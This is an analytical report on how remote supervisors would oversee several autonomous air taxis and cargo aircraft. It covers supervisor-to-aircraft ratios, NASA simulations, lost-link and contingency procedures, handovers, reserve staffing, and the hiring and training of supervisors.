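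NBAA reported that one pilot at the drone delivery company Zipline may monitor up to six aircraft in the United States and more than 20 overseas. Jon Hanlon, a Zipline director, said the aircraft handle their own faults and the pilot steps in for wider problems such as a change in the weather. Zipline's ratios are already well above Wisk's, but its small drones carry packages. An unplanned landing would be more serious for an air taxi with four people on board, so a supervisor would have more reason to intervene.

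Boeing accepts that three aircraft may sometimes be too many for one supervisor. Its example is vectoring, in which a controller steers an aircraft by giving it one heading after another. The supervisor then has to listen, respond and enter each heading, instead of watching the aircraft follow its planned route. Boeing suggests that it "may be beneficial" to reduce the number of aircraft per supervisor during such periods to prevent task saturation (having more to do than one can manage), but it does not say by how much.

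Lowering the number of aircraft per supervisor in bad weather would affect staffing, because weather that leads controllers to vector one air taxi is likely to affect others nearby. Suppose ten supervisors are overseeing 30 aircraft, a ratio of 1:3, when a storm blocks the main route and the operator cuts the ratio to 1:2. The operator now needs 15 supervisors. It could keep five more on standby or stop new departures until enough aircraft had landed. If it kept five on standby, it would be paying 15 supervisors even on days when ten were enough.

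### When two controllers call at once

A supervisor overseeing three aircraft may have to respond to three controllers. Boeing acknowledges that more than one could give spoken instructions at the same time. It classes this as normal but exceptional, because controllers should rarely need to intervene.

A pilot in a cockpit usually talks to one controller at a time, and that controller can hear when another pilot is speaking on the frequency and wait. A supervisor overseeing several aircraft may have to talk to two controllers on separate frequencies. Those controllers cannot hear each other, so neither would know that the supervisor was already busy.

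A rough calculation shows how often a supervisor of three aircraft might face overlapping calls. Suppose a controller makes one unexpected call during each 30-minute flight and the exchange lasts 15 seconds, close to the average NASA researchers measured for simulated air taxi calls. When a call comes in, the chance that a call about one of the other two aircraft is already under way is 2 × 15 seconds divided by 1,800 seconds, or about 1.7%. At six flights an hour, the supervisor would face an overlap about once every ten hours. Among ten supervisors, it would happen about once an hour. The calculation assumes that calls arrive at random, but bad weather would bunch them together.

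Boeing requires the supervisor to comply with both controllers, and it lists three possible aids:

- **One-button replies:** The supervisor presses a button, and the system acknowledges the instruction and carries it out.
- **One sector per supervisor:** Each supervisor works with a single controller's area and hands an aircraft to a colleague when it leaves.
- **Monitoring several frequencies:** Equipment helps the supervisor follow the radio traffic in more than one area.

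Each of these methods has a drawback that Boeing does not discuss. A one-button reply saves time, but a supervisor could press it before fully understanding the instruction. Keeping each supervisor to one sector would remove most simultaneous calls, but it would add a handover every time an aircraft crossed a boundary. Monitoring several frequencies does not help a person understand two voices at once. Boeing says that human factors studies and operational testing must prove them all safe before anyone uses them.

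### What NASA has learned about larger numbers

NASA has tested how radio calls build up as one person supervises more air taxis. In a 2022 experiment, which Saephan and Sadler summarize, 12 licensed pilots with an average of about 5,000 flight hours supervised simulated air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. Each pilot had four aircraft in some trials and 12 in others. A northbound flight required seven calls to controllers, such as requests to depart or to cross an airport's airspace.

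With 12 aircraft, the pilots' workload scores nearly reached the top of NASA's scale. Mistakes such as using the wrong call sign or frequency were common even with four. Replacing some or all of the pilots' voice calls with text messages made no significant difference to their workload. Switching to digital messages may therefore not be enough to let each supervisor oversee more aircraft. Software may have to handle the messages for them, as Boeing expects it to do in the long term.

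Saephan and Sadler then used the recordings to model the radio calls as a queue, like customers waiting for a single cashier. The model needs two quantities, which are how often calls arise and how long each one takes. Multiplying them gives the share of time that the pilot spends on the radio, written ρ. The average wait before a call can begin is then:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × average length of a call

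With four aircraft, a call came up about every 52 seconds and took 14.7 seconds, so ρ was 0.284. The average wait was 0.284 / 0.716 × 14.7, or about six seconds. As ρ approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows very quickly. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each number of aircraft, with these results:

| Aircraft per pilot | Share of time on the radio | Average wait per call |
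|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds |

Tripling the number of aircraft from four to 12 made the average wait almost ten times as long. In one run with 12 aircraft, the pilot would have been on the radio for eleven and a half minutes without a break, while the longest stretch in a comparable run with four was 59 seconds.

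Saephan and Sadler did not model a pilot overseeing three aircraft, but extending their trend to three suggests the pilot would be on the radio about 21% of the time. Wisk's supervisor should make fewer calls than these pilots did, because one clearance would cover the whole flight. Routine radio calls alone are therefore unlikely to prevent one supervisor from overseeing three aircraft.

The model leaves out the supervisor's other work, including monitoring the aircraft, reviewing flight plans and changing routes. It also assumes that the supervisor can switch between aircraft instantly, which the researchers call the best case. The modeled calls are ones that the supervisor starts and can usually make a few seconds late. A delay of a few seconds matters much more when a controller orders an immediate turn to avoid another aircraft.

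The results also suggest that reducing the number of aircraft is not always safer, since a supervisor can have too little to do. Earlier research found that people controlling several drones performed worse when they were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. By this standard, four aircraft would be too few on radio work alone, and six to ten would be about right. Saephan and Sadler doubt that the standard carries over directly to air taxis.

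A second NASA team, at the Langley Research Center in Virginia, studied the supervisor's screens. The researchers flew five drones at once, with each supervisor monitoring only one, and then simulated supervising several. They also showed operators still images of a display with 10 vehicles. The operators worried about the amount of information, and the researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to 10 would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface.

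Aerospace America quoted a consultant, Virginia Stouffer, who concluded from the team's January 2026 presentation that more than four aircraft would be a problem. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the number depends on what the operator has to do and that no single answer fits every kind of aircraft. The study supports caution about 10 vehicles, but it does not establish that four are safe or how many air taxis with passengers on board one person could supervise.

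### NASA's work on cargo aircraft

NASA also studied remotely supervised cargo aircraft in its Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles project. *About Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles* describes the hope that a pilot will one day remotely fly several large aircraft at once to airports across the country. On the ratio, NASA wrote only that one pilot "could potentially manage multiple aircraft". It added that the aircraft would need to detect and avoid hazards automatically, in case a pilot handling several of them was slow to respond.

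The project relied heavily on expert judgment. NASA's *PAAV Concept Document* lists four tabletop exercises, a simulation with human participants, a numerical simulation and other analyses behind its proposals. The fourth tabletop is the most relevant to the number of aircraft per supervisor. Wolter and Davikoff's *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations* describes how experts worked through scenarios in which remote pilots each managed several large aircraft and passed them to one another. Such an exercise can reveal gaps in a procedure, but it cannot measure how many aircraft a tired person can supervise.

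NASA has since ended the project, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles Subproject* page. Cargo developers who want each supervisor to oversee three or five aircraft will need other evidence to persuade the FAA.

### The July 2026 simulation

Wisk has gone further than the cargo companies in publicly testing a specific ratio. On July 15, 2026, it announced that it had tested one supervisor for three aircraft (1:3) in a simulation with NASA, the same exercise in which its supervisors talked to controllers in a NASA tower simulator. The exercise followed joint work that Wisk and NASA announced in May 2025, according to AIN (2026).

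The simulation lasted four days. The supervisors used Wisk's remote supervision system, and NASA's controllers sat in Future Flight Central, a two-story facility that displays a full-scale, 360-degree view of an airport. The simulated air taxis flew alongside conventional traffic between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 kilometers apart. At Boeing's planned cruising speeds, the trip would take a little under 20 minutes.

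Wisk and NASA wrote the scenarios together, covering both normal flights and flights disrupted by failures or unexpected events. Annie Cheng, Wisk's lead program manager for operations, told Brinkmann of Aerospace America that the disruptions included an aircraft having to abandon its approach and land elsewhere, and a supervisor facing more than one emergency at a time. Simultaneous emergencies are especially relevant because they cannot happen to someone who supervises a single aircraft.

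Besides response times, the teams recorded how long tasks were delayed and how well the supervisors understood what was happening around them. They measured workload with two questionnaires. NASA's Task Load Index covers several kinds of strain, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The Bedford Workload Scale measures how much spare capacity a person had during the task. Spare capacity is worth measuring because the supervisor will need it when something goes wrong with a second aircraft.

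Wisk announced that the exercise "substantiates the feasibility" of 1:3, but the announcement included no results for any of these measures and did not refer to a NASA report. Wisk also did not say how many supervisors took part, how much training they had, or whether they performed differently with three aircraft than with one. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much difficulty the two extra aircraft added.

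Wisk declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights the teams simulated at a time or in a day. Cheng said only that there was "more than one flight in the air at a time", so outsiders cannot tell how long each supervisor had all three aircraft in flight, or how often the emergencies overlapped.

Aerospace Testing International wrote that the simulation showed one supervisor can manage three aircraft. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* described it as a test of whether one could, which fits the published evidence better. The simulation is good evidence that Wisk has a working supervisor station for three aircraft and that NASA took the idea seriously enough to test it, but it is weak evidence about safety until the results are public.

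Wisk also called the exercise the first of its kind in controlled airspace, according to Brinkmann. That may be true of Wisk's exact arrangement, but the pilots in NASA's 2022 experiment took their four or 12 simulated air taxis through controlled airspace, including the busy area around San Francisco International Airport.

The routes probably made the task easier than it would be in some real services. The aircraft flew between the same two airfields along fixed paths, so a supervisor could learn the route well. A service with a dozen vertiports would have more routes, more controllers and more places to divert to. On the other hand, Wisk deliberately included demanding scenarios, and supervisors might cope better after several months in the job.

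### People per aircraft in the flights so far

Real flights have used far more people than the plans call for. The table counts only the pilots and supervisors mentioned in public accounts, and leaves out engineers, ground crew and anyone else who helped.

| Flight | On board | Supervising from the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Hollister, November 2023 | Nobody | One remote pilot |
| Hollister, November 2024 | One safety pilot | One remote pilot |
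| Hawaii, July 2025 | One safety pilot | Staff in Guam, number not given |
| California to North Carolina, September 2026 | One safety pilot | Staff at two sites, number not given |
| Albuquerque, October 2026 | One safety pilot | One remote pilot |

The 2023 flight came closest to the planned arrangement, since Reliable Robotics used one remote pilot and nobody on board, a ratio of 1:1. Rose told Cargo Facts that taking the pilot out required a detailed safety analysis of everything the team would do, and substantially more work than for the company's smaller Cessna in 2019. The same ratio may not be practical for daily service if it takes this much preparation.

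A year later, the company flew a Caravan at Hollister again, this time with a safety pilot. NASA used the flight to test whether a ground-based radar could warn the remote pilot about nearby aircraft. Gate Checked's *NASA Begins Remote-Controlled Cargo Plane Trials* dates the flight to November 2024. The number of people on board has therefore not fallen steadily from one flight to the next, although the safety pilot's return is not necessarily a step backward, since the purpose was to test the radar.

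Joby's flights have covered much greater distances. During a Pacific exercise in July 2025, its Caravan flew daily among the Hawaiian islands, supervised from a ground station thousands of miles away in Guam. *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* (Clouse, 2025) reports that every flight carried a safety pilot, who never needed to touch the controls. Ryan reports that Joby's system had completed more than 400 flights by the time of the coast-to-coast trip in September 2026. The Pacific and coast-to-coast flights are useful evidence about the automation and the command link, but they do not test divided attention because the supervisors had only one aircraft to watch.

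The Albuquerque flights also used two pilots for one aircraft. According to *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026), Reliable Robotics will soon expand the flights to other airports. If the company then flies two Caravans at once, it will have to choose between a remote pilot for each and one for both.

None of the public accounts of these five demonstrations describes one person supervising two aircraft in the air. Four of the five used at least two people per aircraft. Wisk plans to use one person for every three aircraft, which is at most a sixth as many people per aircraft. Removing the safety pilot would halve the number of people, and the rest of the reduction would require each supervisor to oversee three aircraft, which Wisk has so far reported only in simulation.

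## What happens when an aircraft has a problem or loses its link

If something goes wrong on a Wisk air taxi, the aircraft's software is supposed to start a stored procedure and then notify the supervisor, who may override the procedure as long as the command link still works. Boeing applies this rule to six contingencies (failures and unexpected events that take a flight off its normal plan).

| Contingency | First response | What the supervisor learns | Override |
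|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | The aircraft tries to reconnect and keeps to its cleared route | The link is down | Not until the link returns |
| Loss of detect and avoid | A stored procedure, details unpublished | Notification from the aircraft | Yes |
| Loss of GPS | The aircraft navigates by other means | Notification from the aircraft | Yes |
| Propulsion failure | A stored procedure, such as a diversion | Notification from the aircraft | Yes |
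| Battery failure | The aircraft diverts if it can no longer reach its destination | Notification and battery readings | Yes |
| Medical emergency | A passenger can press a help button | Not specified | Yes |

### Failures on board

An aircraft that loses GPS would need a second way to find its position. Boeing's example is an inertial navigation system, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements. GPS reception is already a known problem at a few planned vertiports. A supervisor's override may not help much after GPS is lost, because the supervisor relies largely on the position the aircraft reports.

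A propulsion or battery failure leaves less time. Throughout the flight, the software tracks the best places to land with the energy remaining. The first choice is another vertiport with room for an extra arrival. If none is within reach, the aircraft can use a prepared emergency landing zone, which has command-link coverage and equipment that monitors whether the site is clear. The last resort is open ground that the operator has surveyed in advance, such as a golf course.

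The supervisor can override the software's choice, for instance if they know that the golf course is hosting a tournament. They would have to do so quickly, because an air taxi descending from a cruising altitude of 1,200 feet at 1,000 feet a minute would land in just over a minute.

Boeing gives the least detail about what happens when an aircraft loses its detect and avoid function. The aircraft could continue along its fixed route while controllers keep other traffic away, or it could land early, but the concept does not specify which. The choice matters because in some of the airspace air taxis would use, controllers do not separate them from every small private aircraft.

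The rule does not suit medical emergencies well, because flight software cannot tell that a passenger is having a heart attack. Besides calling the hospitality staff, passengers can use the help button to trigger a contingency or emergency procedure. Someone must then decide whether to continue to a vertiport where an ambulance can meet the aircraft or land sooner elsewhere. Boeing makes the hospitality staff responsible for passengers' health but does not describe how they and the supervisor would make this decision together.

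### A lost link, step by step

A failing link may fade in and out before it stops altogether, so the aircraft needs a rule for when to treat it as lost. *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, cites a proposal to an international aviation panel that would have the aircraft wait 30 seconds before treating the link as lost when it is within 30 nautical miles of its departure or arrival airport, and four minutes elsewhere.

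At 120 knots, an air taxi covers one nautical mile in 30 seconds and eight in four minutes. Boeing expects trips of 30 to 60 nautical miles, so if vertiports counted as airports, the 30-second limit would apply to almost the whole flight. Boeing has not published its own waiting time.

Its lost-link sequence runs as follows:

1. The aircraft tries to reconnect while it continues along the route that controllers last cleared.
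2. If it fails, it sets its transponder, the radio that identifies it on controllers' screens, to 7400, the code for a lost link.
3. The supervisor contacts controllers by another route, checks that the aircraft is transmitting 7400 and confirms that it is following its lost-link procedure.
4. Controllers begin their own lost-link procedures.
5. Vertiport managers make sure that landing sites are available along the route.
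6. The aircraft completes the flight. If something else fails on the way, it starts an emergency procedure without asking for approval.

A supervisor who loses the link may also lose the use of the aircraft's radio, and so needs another way to reach air traffic controllers. Where controllers accept calls over a ground network, the normal voice connection could keep working.

The link could also fail just after a controller has turned the aircraft off its route. Boeing therefore requires "closed loop trajectories", so that the aircraft always has a complete path to follow.

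Xwing's design is similar but less specific. After a network outage, an equipment failure or a long interruption, the aircraft can declare a lost link, and monitoring software in the control center alerts the supervisor. The aircraft either continues or diverts to a second location, depending on its stored plan. The supervisor can reach controllers by other means if necessary. Paul and Murphy do not mention a transponder code or explain how Xwing would choose between continuing and diverting.

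Boeing expects lost links to be very rare but gives no rate. It does not class a lost link as an emergency, because the aircraft can still fly and land safely. Controllers may still have a lot to do, since they cannot redirect the aircraft and must move other traffic out of its way.

Sakakeeny and colleagues at NASA estimated how much traffic a lost link could involve. They simulated 99 flights by uncrewed Cessna Caravans into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, among about 4,700 real flights from one day in January 2022. For Caravans arriving from the southeast, the standard lost-link procedure led over Dallas-Fort Worth International, one of the world's busiest airports. The median flight came within three nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of six other aircraft. A longer route around the busy airspace reduced this to three.

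The recorded aircraft could not react to the Caravans, so these figures show how many aircraft might have had to move, not how many would have been in danger. Air taxis on their own fixed routes should disturb less traffic. Still, the result shows that a predictable lost-link route can disrupt other aircraft, and that planners can improve the route before the flight.

### A rehearsal in Rotterdam

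In *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities*, Bleakley and Sunil describe a lost link in a simulation with experienced controllers and a military drone pilot. The aircraft was a SkyGuardian, a large drone made by General Atomics, which paid for the research. Its link failed as it climbed away from Rotterdam airport. The drone switched its transponder to code 7400 and flew a preset route to a waiting point at 3,000 feet, its last cleared altitude.

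About 20 seconds after the failure, the remote pilot telephoned the approach controller, and they confirmed what the drone would do. The controller put the call on speaker so the remote pilot could hear the radio traffic. Pilots of other aircraft could not hear the call.

On its way to the waiting point, the drone came into conflict with a Boeing 737, whose pilot ignored the collision warning as the experimenters had instructed. The drone descended automatically, then returned to 3,000 feet and circled at the waiting point until the link came back. The controllers preferred the automatic return to 3,000 feet because it made a second conflict less likely. Boeing's supervisor could not command that return without a link either, so the aircraft would have to do it by itself.

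The rehearsal supports the basic sequence in Boeing's plan, including the call by another route. The response would probably take longer than 20 seconds in regular service, because the remote pilot in the rehearsal had only one aircraft and knew about the planned conflict in advance. A supervisor with three aircraft might already be talking to another controller when the link failed.

### What Reliable Robotics has published

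Reliable Robotics does not appear to have published a step-by-step lost-link procedure. According to Aerospace Testing International, the company plans to include contingency and emergency procedures in its second certificate, for flights with the pilot on the ground. The FAA would therefore have to review them.

The company has published more about how it hopes to prevent a lost link. Macey (2026) reports in *Reliable Robotics Advances Safety-Critical UAS Datalinks* that the Caravan uses two satellite networks, Iridium and Viasat, plus ground radios for busy areas, such as around airports. If one connection fails, another may still work.

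Reliable helps write industry standards for command links. Under existing US guidance, which Sakakeeny and colleagues summarize, an arriving aircraft that loses its link continues to the end of its last clearance, goes to the start of the published approach in its flight plan, flies that approach and lands. Reliable's Caravan may well do the same, but the company has not confirmed this.

In August 2025, Reliable Robotics announced that it would develop lost-link simulations with NASA. That December, it announced a contract to add flight tests of lost-link procedures and of flying with weak or no GPS. The tests would end with a demonstration with nobody on board. Neither announcement includes results.

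In a September 2025 report to the FAA, Reliable Robotics described detect-and-avoid tests near Hollister, with 56 staged encounters between its Caravan and either a small airplane or a drone. The collision-avoidance software gave appropriate guidance in only 67.7% of the encounters the company assessed. When the Caravan needed to act, the guidance came too late 25.8% of the time. The company suspected poor data from a sensor that tracks other aircraft by their transponders.

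This was a prototype, and the tests were meant partly to find such faults, but they show that detect and avoid can fail partially. A stored procedure for its loss helps only if the aircraft detects that the system has stopped working properly, and late guidance might not trigger that procedure.

The same tests showed that two of the contingencies on Boeing's list can be connected. Reliable sent its ground radar's data to the aircraft by radio. The radio link responded quickly, but its continuity fell slightly short of the company's own requirement, and it dropped out along parts of some flight paths. In a system built this way, an aircraft that loses its link could also lose the ground radar data and have only its onboard sensors to find other traffic.

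### When the workstation fails but the link does not

A supervisor can lose control of an aircraft even when its link is working. In August 2021, a US Air Force Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, had been in the air for 14 hours when its ground workstation froze. The drone had a stored plan for returning to base. Marchbank recounts in *The unseen hand* that the remote pilot did not cut the link, which left the drone higher than it should have been. It missed the runway, tried to go around and crashed several miles from the base in North Dakota. Air Force investigators concluded that it would have made a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link.

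The Global Hawk could fly home on its own, but a person first had to recognize when to let it do so. Boeing's list of contingencies does not include a frozen workstation. If a multi-vehicle supervisor's workstation froze, it could affect three aircraft at once, and unless the system detected the fault itself, someone would have to disconnect the aircraft or move them to another workstation.

### Passing aircraft to a colleague

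If one aircraft needs a supervisor's full attention, Boeing expects the supervisor to keep that aircraft and colleagues to take over the supervisor's others. This makes sense because the supervisor already knows what has happened to it. Boeing has not published the handover procedure. Xwing's system can transfer control between sites as well as within one center, so supervisors elsewhere could also take over aircraft.

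A command can transfer control of an aircraft to a new supervisor, but the supervisor must also understand the flight. Suppose the aircraft is four minutes from landing and a controller has just told it to slow down. The new supervisor needs to know about that instruction, which controller gave it, and whether the aircraft has slowed down. They also need to know how much battery is left and where the aircraft will go if it cannot land as planned. In the 30 seconds they might spend finding out, the aircraft would fly another nautical mile.

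A supervisor who accepts a flight before departure first reviews its mission intent. Boeing does not explain whether a colleague must also review it before taking over in flight. That review would delay the handover, but without it the colleague would be responsible for a plan they had not read.

The new supervisor must also be able to predict what the software will do next. Kurt Carraway, a former Global Hawk instructor quoted in the National Academies' *Considerations for a Remote Pilot in Command* (2018), said this is very difficult during a failure for someone who does not understand how the aircraft is "thinking". His remark suggests a screen showing only position, speed and battery charge would not be enough for a safe handover.

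Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher at San Jose State University and NASA, told Marchbank that handovers between remote pilots differ from those in a cockpit because the departing pilot may be on another continent or may go home while the aircraft is still flying. The new pilot therefore may not be able to turn and ask a question. Hobbs suggested banning interruptions during handovers, much as airlines restrict cockpit conversation at low altitude.

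That would be practical at a planned shift change. In an emergency, the departing supervisor may be only a few desks away but too busy to answer. The receiving supervisor may also have had little to do until then, and Hobbs warns that going suddenly from monotony to an emergency can startle people. These are an expert's judgments, and the companies have not published handover times or error rates.

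### How many supervisors a center needs in reserve

Suppose ten supervisors at a center oversee 30 aircraft, three each. If one aircraft has an emergency, its supervisor gives it their full attention, leaving the other 29 aircraft to the other nine supervisors. At three each, they can oversee only 27, so either two supervisors each take a fourth aircraft or one takes two extra.

An eleventh supervisor would solve this. More generally, if *e* aircraft out of *A* each need a supervisor to themselves and everyone else may oversee up to three, the center needs:

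supervisors = *e* + (*A* − *e*) / 3, rounded up

For 30 aircraft, the requirement grows as follows:

| Aircraft needing full attention | Supervisors needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 15 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 |

A small reserve of supervisors is enough for isolated failures. Two extra supervisors could handle three emergencies at once, although in practice they would also need to cover breaks.

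Short flights help too. With 30 aircraft on 30-minute flights, one lands every minute on average. If the operator stopped new departures as soon as the emergency began, the excess of two aircraft would be gone in about two minutes, though some supervisors would be managing landings during that time. Boeing has not specified whether it would allow this temporary excess or require spare staff.

### Weather and network outages

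A storm or a network outage can affect many aircraft at once, leaving supervisors with no spare capacity to help each other. In bad weather the links may still work, and the fleet manager plans a response for the whole fleet, but each supervisor has to approve the changes to their own flights. If each review took one minute, a supervisor's third aircraft would wait two minutes for its review to begin. The aircraft would also compete for landing sites. Boeing wants vertiport managers to keep spaces free for diverted aircraft but does not say how many.

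In a network outage, a supervisor gains nothing by handing an aircraft to a colleague on the same network, because the colleague cannot command it either. The supervisors' main job would be to call controllers. Suppose a supervisor lost the links to all three of their aircraft, made the first call after 20 seconds, as the pilot did in the Rotterdam simulation, and spent a minute on each call. If the aircraft were in three different controllers' areas, the third controller would wait two minutes and 20 seconds for a call. By then that controller's aircraft would have flown more than four nautical miles. The 7400 code would alert the controller earlier, but it does not include the aircraft's planned route.

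Xwing and Reliable have both chosen to use several networks, which makes a complete outage less likely but does not protect against a power or software failure in the control center. Xwing can transfer aircraft to another site, which could help in that case if the second site had enough free supervisors. If each supervisor handled three aircraft, taking over 30 would require ten supervisors.

An aircraft could also lose its link in bad weather. Controllers must be told if the aircraft then leaves its planned path to avoid the weather, according to Unmanned Airspace's account of a demonstration of lost-link technology at Griffiss International Airport in New York. Otherwise, they may clear other traffic away from a route the aircraft is no longer following. The supervisor could not reliably pass on the change, because the aircraft cannot report it to them while the link is down.

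### The decisions left to people

For most of these problems, the companies rely on the aircraft to finish its flight safely without human help. Boeing assumes enough automation on board to do so after any of the listed contingencies, even with no link. Paul and Murphy write that Xwing's aircraft does not need a human to complete a mission. If the aircraft can do this, a crowded control room is much less dangerous, because an aircraft can safely go several minutes without a supervisor's attention.

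The evidence that an aircraft can finish its flight alone is still limited. Boeing presents this as a design assumption, and most of the Caravan flights had a safety pilot on board. Finishing alone is also easiest when only one thing has gone wrong. An aircraft that has lost its link can land as planned if the vertiport is open, but if the vertiport has closed and the battery is low, it must find another place to land without help.

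Boeing's plan leaves several decisions to people even when the automation works as intended. The supervisor decides whether to override an automatic diversion or choice of landing site, and when an aircraft with a problem needs so much attention that colleagues should take over the supervisor's other aircraft. The supervisor also decides what to do if permission to land does not come, as on a normal flight. In a medical emergency, people on the ground must choose where the aircraft should land, probably after speaking to the passengers.

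## Who would be hired as a supervisor and how they would be trained

Wisk wants supervising to become a new profession, open to people who could not work as pilots. Reliable Robotics and Joby, whose staff already supervise real flights from the ground, are recruiting experienced pilots. All three companies have published more about who they want to hire than about how they would train them.

### Wisk's new profession

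In its November 1, 2023 post *Creating a New Role in Aviation*, Wisk promised jobs to people whom pilot medical rules exclude. It said that a person in a wheelchair, for example, could not qualify to fly a commercial airliner but could supervise air taxis. This makes sense because a supervisor would not use pedals. Other medical demands would remain, because a supervisor has to hear controllers, read several displays and stay alert for a whole shift. Air traffic controllers, who also work on the ground, have to pass medical examinations.

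Wisk added that not just anyone could do the job, but it did not yet know whether a supervisor should be a commercial pilot, an air traffic controller or both. The company planned to find out through tests with the FAA and NASA and then propose requirements, which the FAA would have to approve.

Wisk does not appear to have settled the question publicly since then. Painter (2025), its chief financial officer, told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Tyler Painter* that the aircraft would be supervised by "remote crewmembers," a term that fits any of these backgrounds.

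The concept paper suggests the supervisor would more likely be a pilot, because Boeing and Wisk expect flights to meet the existing definition of a pilot for instrument flight. US rules generally require the pilot in command of an instrument flight by a small cargo or charter airline to have a commercial certificate, an instrument rating and at least 1,200 hours of flying. *Annotated Bibliography (1997–2021)*, a review for the FAA by Hu, Nelson and colleagues (2022), found no separate rules for uncrewed air carriers beyond those for small drones and individual exemptions.

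If the FAA held supervisors to the ordinary pilot requirements, most of the wider pool of candidates that Wisk described would be ineligible. Wisk would need an exemption for them, or the FAA would have to create a new kind of license. Boeing already expects to rely on waivers and exemptions for other parts of the operation, so a request like this would fit the plan. Until the FAA decides, it is uncertain whether people without a pilot's medical certificate could hold these jobs.

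### The pilots whom companies are hiring

Reliable Robotics' *Part 135 Line Pilot*, a job advertisement connected with a military contract in Guam, describes a pilot who flies cargo for the company's airline, takes part in operational tests, and flies experimental Caravans both from the cockpit and from the ground. Applicants need 1,200 flight hours, including 100 at night, and a first- or second-class medical certificate. The company prefers but does not require experience operating drones. The salary is $130,000 to $150,000 a year.

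Reliable Robotics sets the same minimum hours and ratings in a separate advertisement for captains at its Albuquerque cargo airline. A pilot who will spend part of the job on the ground therefore needs as much cockpit experience as a conventional cargo captain.

Reliable Robotics requires more of its *Lead Test Pilot*, who must have 1,500 flight hours, 500 of them in turbine aircraft, and experience doing a second job while flying, such as firefighting or crop dusting. The company does not explain this last requirement. It may want evidence that a pilot can manage a mission without neglecting the aircraft, which would also be useful to a ground supervisor.

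Joby's remote pilots work in Concord, California. One of them was there on September 30, 2026, when the company's automated Caravan landed in Salt Lake City, 700 miles away, with a safety pilot on board. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *A plane controlled from California just landed in Utah* (2026), Joby's president of operations, Bonny Simi, said flights with nobody on board would probably begin in 2027.

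Joby Aviation wants applicants for one of these jobs, *Flight Research Senior Remote Pilot*, to have experience with either crewed aircraft or Group 5 drones, the US military's largest class. A military drone pilot who has spent little time in a cockpit may therefore be eligible. The company also requires a second-class medical certificate, which commercial pilots normally need.

Joby Aviation is recruiting an operational test pilot who will command the Caravan from the cockpit on some flights and run the ground station when nobody is on board. Another position, *Operational Test Remote Pilot*, centers on the ground station. The company is also preparing for commercial service, and in June it advertised for a manager to bring remotely piloted Caravans into its airline operation (Joby Aviation, *Chief Pilot*, 2026).

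Wisk, too, wants very experienced pilots for its test program. Wisk's *Sr. Staff Test Pilot* lists piloting the company's uncrewed aircraft and approving their planned trajectories among the duties. Seeking such experienced test pilots is consistent with Wisk's hopes for the supervisor's job, because testing an unproven aircraft requires far more engineering knowledge than supervising a certified one.

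| Job | Experience required | Medical certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable Robotics line pilot | 1,200 flight hours | First or second class |
| Reliable Robotics lead test pilot | 1,500 flight hours | Second class or higher |
| Joby senior remote pilot | Crewed aircraft or large drones | Second class |
| Wisk senior staff test pilot | 12 years of flight testing | Second class or higher |
| Wisk multi-vehicle supervisor | Not settled publicly | Not settled publicly |

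Only the last job in the table involves supervising several aircraft at once, and it is the only one without published requirements.

### How much the test results depend on the people

Danah Tommalieh, the remote pilot for Reliable Robotics' 2023 flight with nobody on board, was unusually well prepared. Rose told AOPA that the company did not know at first who the remote pilot would be. Tommalieh became the natural choice because she had designed the system and knew it best. She also played a major part in developing the training for the position.

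Before the flight, the company ran hundreds of simulations, introducing failures and measuring her responses. Rose compared this to a flight instructor who pulls back the throttle and asks the student what to do next. The team checked that she took the right action, said the right things on the radio and brought the aircraft back to the runway.

Putting the most knowledgeable person in charge of a risky first flight was sensible, but the result shows only that the control station works for someone who helped build it. A new employee might take much longer to find the right command, or might misread a message that was obvious to the designer. Xwing's 2022 demonstration has the same limitation, because the company's flight test operations manager gave the commands.

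Flying experience alone does not seem to be enough to prepare someone to be a supervisor. The experienced pilots in NASA's 2022 air taxi experiment made frequent radio mistakes. Since the experiment included only pilots, it can't show whether controllers, who are used to talking to many aircraft, would have made fewer.

Wisk is in a better position to answer this because it has tested its screens with both pilots and non-pilots. One early round of tests examined how a person supervising several aircraft handled instructions from several controllers. Wisk's *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* (2025) reports that the company also records errors, reaction times, eye movements and heart rate variability while people manage simulated aircraft. The paper calls these people "participants" and does not describe their backgrounds. A year later, when Wisk announced its simulation with NASA, it referred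 to "Wisk's supervisors" without saying whether they were pilots.

The most useful study would compare pilots, controllers and newcomers after the same amount of training. If the newcomers made no more errors than the pilots, Wisk would have a strong argument for a new license. If they made many more, the FAA would have good reason to require pilots, at least at first.

### What the companies have published about training

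The concept paper has one general paragraph about the workforce. In it, Boeing calls for traditional aviation skills together with knowledge of highly automated electric aircraft, and asks governments and companies to invest in education. The paragraph does not specify a syllabus, course length or final test.

Wisk's *Airline Operations Training Manager*, a job advertisement online by May 2024, describes a manager who would develop the curriculum for the "operators, crew members and ground personnel" of the company's own airline. Supervisors would presumably count as operators. The manager would also teach, assess trainees and keep the records that the airline needs for certification.

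Applicants needed seven years of experience managing training for charter or commuter airlines, plus a certificate as a flight instructor or airline transport pilot. Wisk therefore seems to have planned to train supervisors itself, starting from the methods small airlines already use. Those methods would be a reasonable start for subjects such as weather and radio procedure, but few airline instructors have taught anyone to oversee three aircraft at once.

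Wisk may do some of this training in Texas. Painter told Congress that the company and the city of Sugar Land, near Houston, were assessing locations for possible training and maintenance facilities at the city's airport.

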